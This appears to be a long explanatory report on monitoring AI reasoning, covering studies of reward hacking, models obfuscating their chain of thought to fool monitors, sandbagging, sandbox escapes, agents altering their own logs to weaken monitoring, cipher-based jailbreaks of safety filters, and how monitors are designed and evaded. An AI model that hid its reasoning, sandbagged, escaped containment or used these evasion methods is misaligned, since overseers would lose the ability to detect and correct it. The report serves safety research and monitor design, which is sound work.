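Suppose an answer has a probability of 80% after its own reasoning and 20% on average over all 16 pieces of reasoning. The score is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. If a model gives the same negative number whatever its reasoning contains, the two probabilities are equal and the score is zero. A model that reasons honestly about one answer and then gives another therefore gets less reward than before.

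Nobody has to label hacks, but the score measures more than a monitor needs. It combines how much the reasoning reveals about whether the answer is a hack with how much it reveals about everything else in the answer. Training could increase only the second part, so Anwar and colleagues had to test whether the reward helps in practice. The table compares training on this reward with training on a correct reward, which a developer with a flawed grader wouldn't have.

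| Task | Reward | Hacks | Correct verdicts by the monitor | Genuine solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Flawed, with penalty and information reward | 12% | 89% | 71% |
| Programming | Correct | 7% | 92% | 78% |
| Mathematics | Flawed, with penalty and information reward | 1% | 94% | 19% |
| Mathematics | Correct | 3% | 90% | 24% |
| Lean | Flawed, with penalty and information reward | 26% | 51% | 23% |
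| Lean | Correct | 7% | 79% | 34% |

The hacking almost stopped in programming and mathematics. The penalty alone had failed because the model could avoid it and still hack. With the added reward, hiding a hack also had a downside for the model, and honest work became the better option.

In the Lean task, which was harder, about a quarter of the translations were still hacks, and the monitor was right only about half the time. The amount of information in the reasoning was only weakly related to the monitor's accuracy in this task, even before the researchers added the new reward. The model also began copying its complete answer into its reasoning in 53% of cases, which it never did when trained on the correct reward. Removing the copied text hardly changed the monitor's accuracy, although copying could have been an easy way to raise the score. Anwar and colleagues concluded that the model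 was mostly using the reasoning to write drafts.

The reward also needed careful tuning. If it was too weak, some models kept hacking, and if it was too strong, they solved fewer problems or produced meaningless text. A model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 was especially sensitive. Even with good settings, it gave fewer correct answers on mathematics than when it was trained with a correct reward.

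A more basic weakness is that the score uses the model's own probabilities, so reasoning that only the model can interpret would still count as informative. Anwar and colleagues tested this with simple equations, rewarding the model for answering correctly while making the monitor predict that it would fail. In one of five runs with a 3-billion-parameter model, the information reward made the model stop misleading the monitor. The reward partly succeeded in three other runs, and in the last the model developed a private code but did badly at the equations. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the monitor still wrongly rejected 80% of the reasoning until the researchers improved the monitor's instructions.

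These experiments also showed that readability scores can mislead, because reasoning can become more complete and stay clear while becoming less truthful about the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposed two scores from 0 to 4: *legibility*, for whether a person can follow the reasoning, and *coverage*, for whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the answer. Penalizing flagged reasoning on the programming task raised average coverage from 0.8 to 1.7, while the share of correct verdicts fell from 92% to 28%. Legibility was almost perfect throughout. Emmons and colleagues had warned that their scores measure reasoning under normal conditions and can't replace tests against models that try to evade a monitor.

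In December 2026, Bakker and Anwar reported in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that a similar reward also works as a separate stage after other training. They applied it to three models whose reasoning had become less informative, one because of training against a monitor, and the reasoning of all three became easier to monitor. The method needs no monitor during training, so it creates no new pressure to evade one.

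### The monitorability tax

Attackers can lose effectiveness by staying hidden, and developers can lose performance by keeping a model's reasoning monitorable. Baker and colleagues called the developers' loss a *monitorability tax*. In their case, it was the benefit a developer gives up by not training the reasoning directly. Penalizing flagged reasoning improved their models at first, but because it is hard to tell when a model has begun to obfuscate its reasoning, they suggested that developers might have to forgo the improvement.

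*Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, examined a version of the tax that can be measured in computing time. It found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. A developer can often get the same ability from a large model that reasons briefly or a smaller model that reasons at length. The smaller model's reasoning was easier to monitor, but running it took more computation overall.

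The computation needed to write text is roughly proportional to the size of the model times the number of tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with 100 billion parameters solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, and one with 30 billion needs 5,000. The larger model uses 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 units of computation and the smaller one uses 30 × 5,000 = 150,000, which is 50% more. Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on how much harm the monitor prevents.

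Longer reasoning helps a monitor less if the developer also trains the model against that monitor. In Anwar and colleagues' programming experiments, the models that had learned to mislead the monitor wrote the longest reasoning. Extra length helps when the model uses it to work on the problem, but length alone doesn't show that it has.

The information reward produced about 9% fewer genuine solutions than a correct reward in programming, 20% fewer in mathematics and 32% fewer in Lean. A developer who had the correct reward could use it, so a fairer comparison is with the flawed reward alone, which produced far fewer genuine solutions than the information reward on all three tasks.

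### What developers reported in 2026

By 2026, major developers had reason to keep monitors of reasoning out of the reward, but they didn't always succeed. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for its Claude Mythos Preview model disclosed a technical error that had exposed some of the model's reasoning to the reward system. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the error affected about 8% of training episodes, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had the same problem. A separate, much smaller error had already affected Opus 4.6 near the end of its training.

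Redwood, an AI safety research organization, called this a failure of process. It guessed that a few hours spent reading 100 random examples of what the reward system received would have been enough to notice the error. It also noted that Anthropic's case for the safety of these models didn't rely much on monitoring their reasoning, and it praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake.

The next month, OpenAI disclosed that it had made the mistake too. It had run a new automatic system for detecting such errors on past training and found that some of the models that assigned rewards had been able to read the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, a grader with this access had scored 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably small, because seeing the reasoning had no measurable effect on the grader's scores and the model's monitorability score stayed about the same during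 the affected stages of training.

Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed. The reviewer estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern was about rare statements. Suppose a model mentioned a dangerous goal in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader lowered its score only then. That would be about 15 in every million of all attempts, too few to change the average reward or the monitorability score. But training might still teach the model to stop mentioning the goal, which would deprive the developer of evidence that the goal existed.

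Redwood also doubted that these accidents were the main threat to readable reasoning. Ordinary rewards for answers may be a bigger threat, through the spillover that Drori and colleagues described. A Redwood researcher guessed that this spillover explains why Claude models seem to write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, since Claude doesn't distinguish sharply between its reasoning and its answers. Companies also train new models partly on text from older ones, so a new model may inherit reasoning that is already hard to monitor.

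### Whether small experiments predict frontier training

Most of these experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and tasks that made hacking likely. Anwar and colleagues trained their programming models on examples of hacks beforehand. In their mathematics prompt, they told the model that negative answers would earn more, and they used only problems that another small model solved less than 10% of the time. When honest attempts succeed so rarely, a hack may earn more reward even after a heavy penalty. Wong and colleagues found that including easier problems reduced hacking, so a company that trains a much stronger model on a broad mix of tasks might see less hacking.

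Some evidence from larger models supports this objection. Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability at the largest scale in use in late 2025. In March 2026, OpenAI still described the reasoning of current models as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. Its experiments on accidentally grading models' reasoning showed little change in that reasoning, even though almost all of them exposed more attempts to grading than the accidents had.

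But the first clear example came from a frontier model. Baker and colleagues found the hacks during OpenAI's training, and the model had discovered them without hints. Yan and Hewitt tested a model with about 120 billion parameters and two smaller ones. The monitor did poorly on all three, though the largest model's reasoning was easier to monitor than one smaller model's and about as hard to monitor as the other's.

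A small pressure can also matter more in a large training run. Redwood estimated that a frontier run might involve ten trillion tokens. If the grader affected 1.5% of them, and the reasoning changed its verdict in 1% of those cases, about 1.5 billion tokens would have been subject to the pressure. Redwood thought it plausible that this was more reinforcement learning than almost any published experiment on the subject had used. Small experiments may therefore underestimate the danger, not just overestimate it.

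Monitorability may also decline for reasons unrelated to monitors. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several companies and institutes, warned that readable reasoning might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. In September 2026, Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* reported that safety researchers believed OpenAI's Astra model did less of its reasoning in visible text. Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some design changes help models solve problems without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give them more control over what they write. These abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but OpenAI expects its models'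 reasoning to become harder to monitor as the models become more intelligent.

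## How much ability a model loses when it must disguise its work

A model that keeps its plans out of its written reasoning loses ability only if it needed to write them down. In a 2025 paper on stress-testing monitors, Emmons and other researchers distinguished reasoning that a model needs to calculate its answer from reasoning that accompanies an answer it would have given anyway.

A language model asked for 7 × 8 can answer 56 at once, because the product appears many times in its training text. It may write an explanation first, but it could write unrelated text instead and still answer correctly.

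Suppose a model must start with 7, square it, add 1, keep the last three digits, and repeat this fifty times. The first results are 50, 501, 2, 5, 26, 677 and 330. Each depends on the one before, so there is no obvious way to skip ahead. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it can take only so many steps before it has to write something down. The written numbers act as its memory. To hide this calculation, the model can leave the numbers out and probably get the answer wrong, or it can disguise them, which adds work at every step.

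Whether a model needs written reasoning depends on the model as well as the task, just as some people need paper to multiply 38 by 47 and others don't. Researchers can check by comparing the model's success rates with and without written reasoning.

### When the hidden task needs reasoning

In *Can Reasoning Models Obfuscate Reasoning?*, Zolkowski, Xing and colleagues (2025) measured how much ability models lose when they must conceal their reasoning. They chose three harmful tasks that models clearly did better at when they reasoned in writing. Each model did an ordinary job for a user while secretly pursuing the harmful task. The table shows how often it completed the harmful task with and without having to conceal its reasoning.

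| Model | Where it reasoned | Reasoning freely | Concealing its reasoning | Stealth cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Separately from the answer | 60% | 21% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | In the answer | 61% | 21% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Separately from the answer | 77% | 45% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | In the answer | 78% | 33% | 58% |

Performance fell much less on the user's ordinary task than on the hidden one, as one would expect if concealment interfered with the reasoning the hidden task needed. Some of the loss on the hidden task may instead come from the model not attempting it, because the success rate counts unattempted tasks as failures. The stronger model lost less, though two models are too few to establish a trend. Zolkowski and colleagues also found that models differ widely in how far they can obscure their reasoning when pressed.

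OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test with longer calculations, in which models had to solve mathematics problems secretly during a programming job. The problems took Astra, OpenAI's September 2026 model, between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra found the answers, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions detected the hidden work every time. The older GPT-5.6 Sol almost completely failed some problems that it usually solved when it could work openly.

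OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't hide long reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so evasion may be largely limited to harmful tasks that need little reasoning. However, the monitor had an advantage because it was instructed to look for irrelevant mathematics, while real monitors are seldom told what the hidden task is.

The limit is also less restrictive than it sounds, because a model can need written reasoning for a harmful task without needing to write anything incriminating. Suppose a company asks a model to choose among twenty suppliers, and the model secretly favors one of them. Comparing prices, delivery dates and contract terms takes a lot of reasoning, and the model can do all of it openly. It only has to hide a small bias when two offers are close. Hiding reduces a model's ability when the reasoning it needs would also reveal what it is hiding. This happened in the mathematics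 test, where any work on the problem showed that the model was doing something it shouldn't.

Some payloads need hardly any ability. For example, a model can deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, a behavior called *sandbagging*, just by giving wrong answers. When OpenAI told its models Sol and Astra to sandbag and conceal it, a monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

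### What models can do without writing anything

The more a model can do without written reasoning, the more work it can hide without performing worse. Researchers express the ability to work without written reasoning as a *time horizon*, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. They measure length by how long a skilled person would take.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra before its release. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI estimated that Astra's time horizon on mathematics problems without written reasoning was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would make the 30.9-minute estimate too high.

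*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought) covers a wider range of abilities, using 37 sets of tasks from an earlier paper, *Think Fast*. The table shows some of the results for Astra and for GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model.

| Task, with no written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 64% | 89% |
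| Abstract pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Programming contest problems | 54% | 79% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3% | 15% |

The science questions show that models can quickly stop needing written reasoning for a task. When Zhu and colleagues tested several Claude models on the same kind of questions, written reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 25 percentage points, more than on any of their other benchmarks. Astra answers 89% of the science questions correctly without written reasoning.

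The overall horizon is hard to estimate because many of the tasks have become too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets. The usual method fits a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which success falls to 50%. On the short-answer tasks, Astra's curve was so flat that it gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with a very large margin of error. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of tasks, lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which reduced the estimate to 19 minutes. Leaving out the sets that Astra had mastered reduced it to about 9 minutes.

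A reader objected that no evidence supported the imaginary tasks. The researchers replied that Astra already failed many short puzzles, so it would surely fail some very long tasks, and that adding just three imaginary sets would lower the estimate to about an hour. They judged the horizon to be between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption, but the improvement since GPT-5.5 is clear from the raw scores.

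It also came much sooner than the researchers had expected. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted that horizons without written reasoning could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

By definition, a model with a horizon of 20 or 30 minutes fails half the time on tasks of that length, so it can't reliably plan for that long in silence. If the required success rate is 80%, Astra's horizon falls to about 1.5 minutes. A hidden plan with five steps, each with an even chance of working, would succeed about 3% of the time unless the model could notice its mistakes and try again. Horizons also vary by task. Among the 16 sets of tasks that gave a usable figure, they ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to more than two hours, and the typical horizon was 2 or 3 minutes.

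Readers of the estimate disagreed about what it means for safety. One argued that even four minutes of silent thought is enough to consider whether to escape and which harmless-looking actions would help, and that a model on a long job can think for four minutes any number of times. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes is too short for real long-term planning or for getting past good monitors, if AI companies are competent. The disagreement depends on whether a model can combine many short silent thoughts into one long plan, remembering the results of each without writing down anything revealing. The time horizon doesn't measure this ability.

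Even when a model needs to write something, the text may not have to be meaningful. Padding the competition mathematics questions with meaningless text raised Astra's accuracy by as much as 12 percentage points. Part of the benefit of written reasoning apparently comes from the extra computation alone, which gives a monitor no information.

### AISI's report of December 2026

AISI warned in May that oversight was likely to erode. On December 2, it published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a summary of its findings from testing new models before their release. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

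*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of a Chinese news site, reports AISI's newer estimate that Astra could solve, without written reasoning, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested earlier got beyond problems that would take about 6 minutes.

AISI also tested how well models can control what their reasoning contains. Earlier in 2026, models' limited control had looked like a safeguard. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* found that models had little control, and even less on harder tasks and when they needed the reasoning to answer correctly. OpenAI reported that larger models had more control, but that control declined as the reasoning got longer.

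When its reasoning was around 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about how to write it, such as using only lowercase letters, 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time, and the older GPT-5.5 only 1.7%. AISI also found that recent models were better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. So hiding is still hardest on tasks that need the most reasoning. These tests gave models explicit instructions, and AISI gave no figures for how often models do anything similar in ordinary use.

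In a third test, AISI had models try to escape a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that restricts what a model can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model that AISI identified only by a code name.

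The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. It escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, so difficult payloads were again harder to hide than simple ones.

A model that can hide its behavior may not always do so. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own logs and weaken the monitoring of the company's internal work, yet their reasoning remained transparent as they did. But OpenAI also found that its agents wrote much less reasoning after learning that they were being monitored. In 96% of runs in AISI's tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. If models hold back when they suspect a test, measurements like these could overstate how much ability models lose by hiding their work.

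AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehavior that is hard to disguise or takes long reasoning to carry out. It saw no sign that the trends would reverse by themselves.

### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić and colleagues measured the *jailbreak tax*, the accuracy a model loses when a jailbreak is used to evade its safeguards. They counted only the questions the model answered, so refusals didn't count as mistakes.

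The main tests used Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, which normally solved 94% of grade-school mathematics problems and answered 79% of multiple-choice biology questions correctly. These tests made the model refuse one subject or the other, then tried eight ways of bypassing the refusals. The loss in accuracy ranged from almost nothing to more than 90%, and the smallest losses show that making the model refuse hadn't damaged its knowledge. Bypassing Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safeguards, on mathematics problems reworded to sound dangerous, reduced accuracy by as much as 26%.

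Multiple-choice scores understate how much ability a model loses because it can guess. With four options, a model that knows nothing still gets about 25% right. If Llama's accuracy on the biology questions had fallen from 79% to 25%, the measured loss would have been 68% of its original accuracy, even though the model would have been doing no better than guessing.

Nikolić and colleagues thought models might lose more accuracy on harder problems, but found no such pattern. On the most difficult competition problems, one bypass cut the model's accuracy by more than 80% and two others by more than 40%, but two of these three reduced accuracy most on the grade-school problems. That seems to conflict with the idea that hiding weakens a model more when a task needs more reasoning. A possible explanation is that the most damaging bypasses substantially changed the model's instructions. If the changes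 garble a question, the model will answer it wrong whether it is easy or hard.

They also compared versions of Llama with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and found that the larger models lost about as much ability as the smaller ones when they had to disguise their work.

### Stronger models lost less in 2026

In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic reported tests of 28 bypasses on Claude models of different strengths, using five sets of multiple-choice questions in biology and other sciences. The average loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, but 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 when it reasoned at length. Opus 4.6 answering through a bypass outscored an unaltered Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all five sets and came within a few percentage points of an unaltered Opus 4.5 on four of them.

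The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. The three Llama models differed much more in size than in ability. They normally scored 82%, 94% and 95% on the grade-school mathematics, so going from 70 to 405 billion parameters added only about 1 percentage point. The 2026 study covered a wider range of more capable models, some of which could reason at length before answering. It also used ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each bypass, as a determined attacker would. Finally, a stronger model can work out a disguised question but can't recover a detail that a bypass has removed.

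The later study is better evidence about today's models. Its main weaknesses are that all the bypasses were tried on models from one company and that nearly all the tests were multiple-choice, where guessing hides part of the loss in ability.

Much of the improvement came from ciphers, which 19 of the 28 bypasses used to disguise the question and the answer. The weakest model often couldn't decode the question, so it failed before starting on the problem. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't, and across three models, decoding success correlated closely with answer accuracy. For bypasses without ciphers, the loss fell to single digits for models better than Haiku. For complex ciphers, the loss shrank more slowly as models improved, and some that often got past Anthropic's filters still reduced the model's accuracy by about a third.

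A cipher of this kind adds work mainly at the beginning and end of a task. A model that had to reason in cipher would also have to encode every intermediate step, and the small losses in this study don't show that it could do so with as little loss of ability.

The most effective bypass got past the filters on 92% to 100% of harmful requests, while the three protected models lost less than 5% of their accuracy. Zhu and colleagues found no relationship between how well a version of the bypass did against the filter and how much it damaged the answers. There was no trade-off between evasion and ability in this case because whatever satisfies the filter has no bearing on how well the model answers.

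### Harder tasks bring the cost back

Unlike the 2025 study, the 2026 one found larger losses on questions that needed more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, the loss from bypasses was 21.8% on the science questions where reasoning helped most and 12.0% on the biology questions where it helped least. The pattern was strong in the three most capable models, weaker in Claude Sonnet 4 and absent in Haiku 4.5, which did badly on everything. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive because they had only five sets of questions. They propose, but didn't directly test, that handling the disguise takes up some of the capacity the model needs for the problem, and that small errors accumulate from step to step.

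Accumulating errors would make the stealth cost depend on how long a task is relative to the model's ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weaker model gets each step right 99.9% of the time when working openly and 99% when working in disguise. A stronger model makes a tenth as many mistakes in both cases. If errors are independent and the models can't correct them, the results are:

| Model | Steps in the task | Success working openly | Success in disguise | Stealth cost |
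|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 50 | 95% | 61% | 36% |
| Stronger | 50 | 99.5% | 95% | 4% |
| Stronger | 500 | 95% | 61% | 36% |

The improved model loses almost no ability when it must disguise its work on the 50-step task, but on a task ten times as long, it loses as much as the earlier model did on the 50-step task.

The evidence fits this pattern fairly well. When the questions stay fixed while the models improve, as in the 2026 study, stronger models lose less performance by disguising their work. Results for unwritten reasoning show a similar trend, since problems that recently required pages of notes no longer require any. But in a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues tested a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual safety training on a task that required it to act over many steps, and a selection of the bypasses reduced its performance by an average of 40%. That figure isn't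 directly comparable with the 7.7% on questions, because both the model and the set of bypasses were different. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the view that strong models can now hide their work without losing performance. Astra's failure to conceal long calculations and recent models' difficulty controlling very long reasoning are also evidence against that view.

As models improve, they seem to lose less ability when disguising any particular harmful task, but they still lose much of their ability when disguising the hardest tasks they can do. Which of these matters more depends on the task. The answer to a dangerous question doesn't get longer as models improve, so a strong enough model will eventually be able to give it through almost any disguise. Sabotaging a research project over several months will probably stay near the limit of models' abilities for longer.

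The percentage lost can also distract from how much ability is left. An attacker who loses 8% of Opus 4.6's accuracy still gets better answers than one using Sonnet 4.5 at full accuracy. Even if the percentage lost stopped falling, each new model would leave attackers with more ability than the one before.

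## What the costs imply for the design and testing of monitors

Attackers can choose among many disguises with different stealth costs, so a defender can judge a monitor only by predicting which attack they would choose. If an attack does no harm when the monitor catches it, an attacker who wants to do the most harm on average will choose the one with the highest value of

E(x) × (1 − D(x))

which is the payload effect times the chance of escaping. Suppose an overt attack does 100 units of harm but escapes only 10% of the time, and a stealthy one does 60 units and escapes 80% of the time. The overt attack does 10 units on average and the stealthy one 48, so the attacker chooses stealth.

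The defender could then replace the monitor with one that catches more stealthy attacks, or with one that stealthy attacks can pass only by giving up more of their effect:

| Monitor | Effect of the stealthy attack | Share caught | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 20% | 48 |
| Catches twice as many | 60 | 40% | 36 |
| Weakens the payload | 15 | 20% | 12 |

The monitor that weakens the payload catches half as many attacks as the other monitor but leaves a third as much harm, so detection rate alone isn't enough to rank monitors.

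The overt attack limits this improvement. If the stealthy attack's effect fell from 15 units to 10, it would do 8 units of harm on average, so the attacker would switch to the overt attack, which does 10. The measured detection rate would jump from 20% to 90%, but average harm would fall only from 12 units to 10.

The same calculation works for a whole trade-off curve. Suppose an attacker who accepts detection probability d can achieve an effect of at most 100√d. The average harm, 100√d × (1 − d), is largest at d = 1/3, where it is about 38 units. If a monitor halves the achievable effect at every d, the attacker's best choice is still d = 1/3, so the average harm halves while the detection rate stays the same.

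The value of a defense against real attacks also depends on the attacker's next-best option. Jailbreaks tested by Zhu and colleagues can be scored by multiplying the chance of getting past the filter by the share of accuracy the model keeps. The best jailbreak scored at least 87%. Its closest competitor got past the filter 84% of the time on two of the three protected models and lost 10% to 14% of their accuracy, for a score of 72% to 76%. If a filter stopped only the best jailbreak, attackers could switch to the second and keep most of that score.

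Attackers may also lose something when caught, such as an account. If that loss is worth c units, the stealthy attack in the example is worth 48 − 0.2c under the original monitor and 12 − 0.2c under the one that weakens the payload. A loss of 240 units is therefore needed to deter the attack under the original monitor, but only 60 under the other. A spammer with unlimited free accounts loses almost nothing when caught.

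### Read what the payload can't do without

A monitor weakens the payload most when it relies on features the attacker can't change without breaking the attack. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, looked for such *conserved features* in PDF files that carry malware. One detector checked each file for 6,087 structural features, and they identified only 8 of these as conserved. They tested the detector with an automated attack that altered files and kept only versions that still did harm when opened. The attack evaded the original detector with 84 of 100 files, but never evaded a version that checked only the 8 conserved features.

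Ordinary training doesn't reliably find conserved features. When Tong and colleagues used a standard statistical method to pick the 8 most useful features, only 3 were conserved. Malicious files often share signs of carelessness, such as a missing author name, which help a detector until attackers correct them. The structures that malware needs may also be common in harmless files.

For the same reason, a monitor that uses only conserved features is less accurate. At a false positive rate of 4%, the eight-feature detector missed 11% of ordinary malware, while the full detector separated malicious from benign files almost perfectly. Conserved features also help only if the monitor can detect them. Another detector limited to conserved features failed every time against an attack that exploited a flaw in how its software read the files.

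A better method was to keep all the features and train the detector on simulated attacks that could change anything except the conserved ones. This stopped the automated attack on 87% of files for the first detector and 100% for a second. Without that restriction, the same training stopped it on 62% and 70%. Detectors trained on the automated attack itself stopped it at least 96% of the time, but most of them stopped none of the attacks from a different method. The detectors trained on simulated attacks that left the conserved features unchanged stopped all of those attacks.

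For AI agents, actions often meet this standard better than reasoning. An agent that leaks a file has to open it and send it somewhere, whatever it writes beforehand. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that it can fail even when the model needs that reasoning. The agent that secretly favors one supplier, for example, also takes actions that look ordinary, so a monitor would have to compare its choices over many purchases.

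### Fit the monitor on data the attacker can't touch

Every monitor depends on an estimate of what is normal, and an attacker who can shift that estimate may not need to disguise their behavior. In Steinhardt and colleagues' experiments, poisoned data that shifted the filter raised the error on handwritten digits to 40%. A defender can prevent this by fitting the monitor on trusted data, such as records that people have checked or that predate the attacker's access.

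Trusted data are usually scarce, which lets attackers make small changes without being detected. Suppose 10% of harmless outputs have some unusual property, and the defender estimates that share from 400 trusted outputs. The estimate will typically be off by about 1.5 percentage points. If an attacker raises the share by 1 point, the change is within that error, however many new outputs the defender examines. With 40,000 trusted outputs, the typical error falls to 0.15 points and the same attack becomes easy to detect.

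Trusted data also become outdated. If users start asking a model for a new kind of work, a monitor fitted on last year's records may flag much of it. Refitting on recent records reduces these false alarms but gives the attacker another chance to influence the monitor.

### Pool evidence over many observations

A monitor that can barely distinguish harmful outputs from harmless ones individually can still identify harmful sources by averaging its scores over hundreds of outputs. Suppose it gives each output a suspicion score, and harmful outputs score on average a fifth of a standard deviation higher than harmless ones. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, a monitor with a 5% false positive rate catches 7% of harmful outputs when it judges them individually. If it averages the scores of 100 outputs from each source, it catches 64% of harmful sources, and with 400 outputs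 it catches 99%.

The calculation depends heavily on the scores being independent. If a person's writing style raises or lowers all of their scores, so that any two have a correlation of 0.1, averaging the scores of 100 outputs catches only 15% of harmful sources, and no number of outputs catches more than 16%. Comparing each source with its own past behavior can remove some of this shared variation, provided that the past behavior was normal.

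Pooling requires the defender to store records and know which ones belong together. *Multi-Agent AI Control* (Makins, Angelini and colleagues, 2026) found that when several AI agents share an attack, monitoring each agent separately becomes less likely to catch any of them as the number of agents grows. A defender can pool the records of agents that work on the same system, but this also brings in more harmless variation. Pooling does little against a payload that fits in one output, such as a leaked password.

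### Randomize or rewrite what passes through

Randomness can force an attacker to prepare for many possible checks instead of one. Random dropout, for example, made attackers change color photographs about five times as much as they did without it. Paraphrasing removes messages hidden in the wording of a text but not those hidden in its meaning, and it can damage harmless text. Both methods use extra computation.

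Another way to use randomness, which takes fewer resources, is to choose at random which outputs people review. If reviewers read 5% of a model's outputs and 100 of those outputs are harmful, the chance that they read at least one harmful output is 99.4%. The model can't improve its odds by learning which outputs reviewers tend to choose, because they choose at random. If only one output is harmful, however, reviewers have a 5% chance of reading it, and they still have to recognize it as harmful.

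### Combine monitors that fail for different reasons

If two monitors each miss 20% of attacks and their misses are independent, together they miss 4%. If the second monitor misses 80% of the attacks that get past the first, together they miss 16%. Either way, two monitors produce more false positives than one, so keeping the combined false positive rate at 1% requires stricter thresholds for both, which makes each miss more attacks.

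Monitors built on different language models may not be independent enough. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) found that competent monitors disagree less often than weak ones, so developers gain less from combining the monitors they would want to use. Groups of monitors chosen for their diversity did not beat the single best monitor. Changing one monitor's instructions altered its detection rate more than threefold, while adding a model from another family improved neither detection nor diversity. An earlier study had found that groups did better than their individual members, so the benefit of combining monitors seems to depend on which ones a developer starts with.

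A stronger monitor may be a better use of resources than a second weak one. In the multi-agent experiments, a weak monitor missed most attacks, while a stronger one cut the number of successful, undetected attacks by more than a factor of ten.

Monitors are more likely to fail for different reasons if they read different evidence. A company could use one monitor to read an agent's reasoning and another to read its actions, and also check the finished work independently. A model that learns to leave its plans out of its reasoning has not necessarily learned to make faulty work pass inspection. Adding a monitor of a model's internal activations does not guarantee that evasion will greatly reduce its performance. Models in *Neural Chameleons* (2025) evaded such monitors with their standard benchmark performance intact, though task performance fell slightly in experiments by Wong and colleagues.

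### Keep at least one monitor out of training

Baker and colleagues' results show that a model can learn to satisfy the monitor that affects its reward while continuing to misbehave. Developers therefore need a separate monitor that plays no part in training. This monitor can reveal the continued misbehavior, but the developer gives up any improvement that training the model on its verdicts could have produced.

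The separate monitor may still share weaknesses with the one used in training. Wong and colleagues trained a model against a language model judge, and the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges that weren't used in training also fell, by 30% to 34%. These estimates come from only three training runs and are very uncertain, with plausible values from 12% to 51%. Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges or better instructions might have reduced the effect. Still, a developer can't assume that a monitor is unaffected because it wasn't used in training.

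Selecting among finished models can have the same effect as training against the monitor. Suppose 20 training runs all produce models that misbehave, and the separate monitor has a 10% chance of passing each one. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one model passes is 88%. A developer who releases the first model to pass has optimized against the monitor without including it in the reward. The developer can avoid this by using one monitor to choose a model and another to check the chosen model once.

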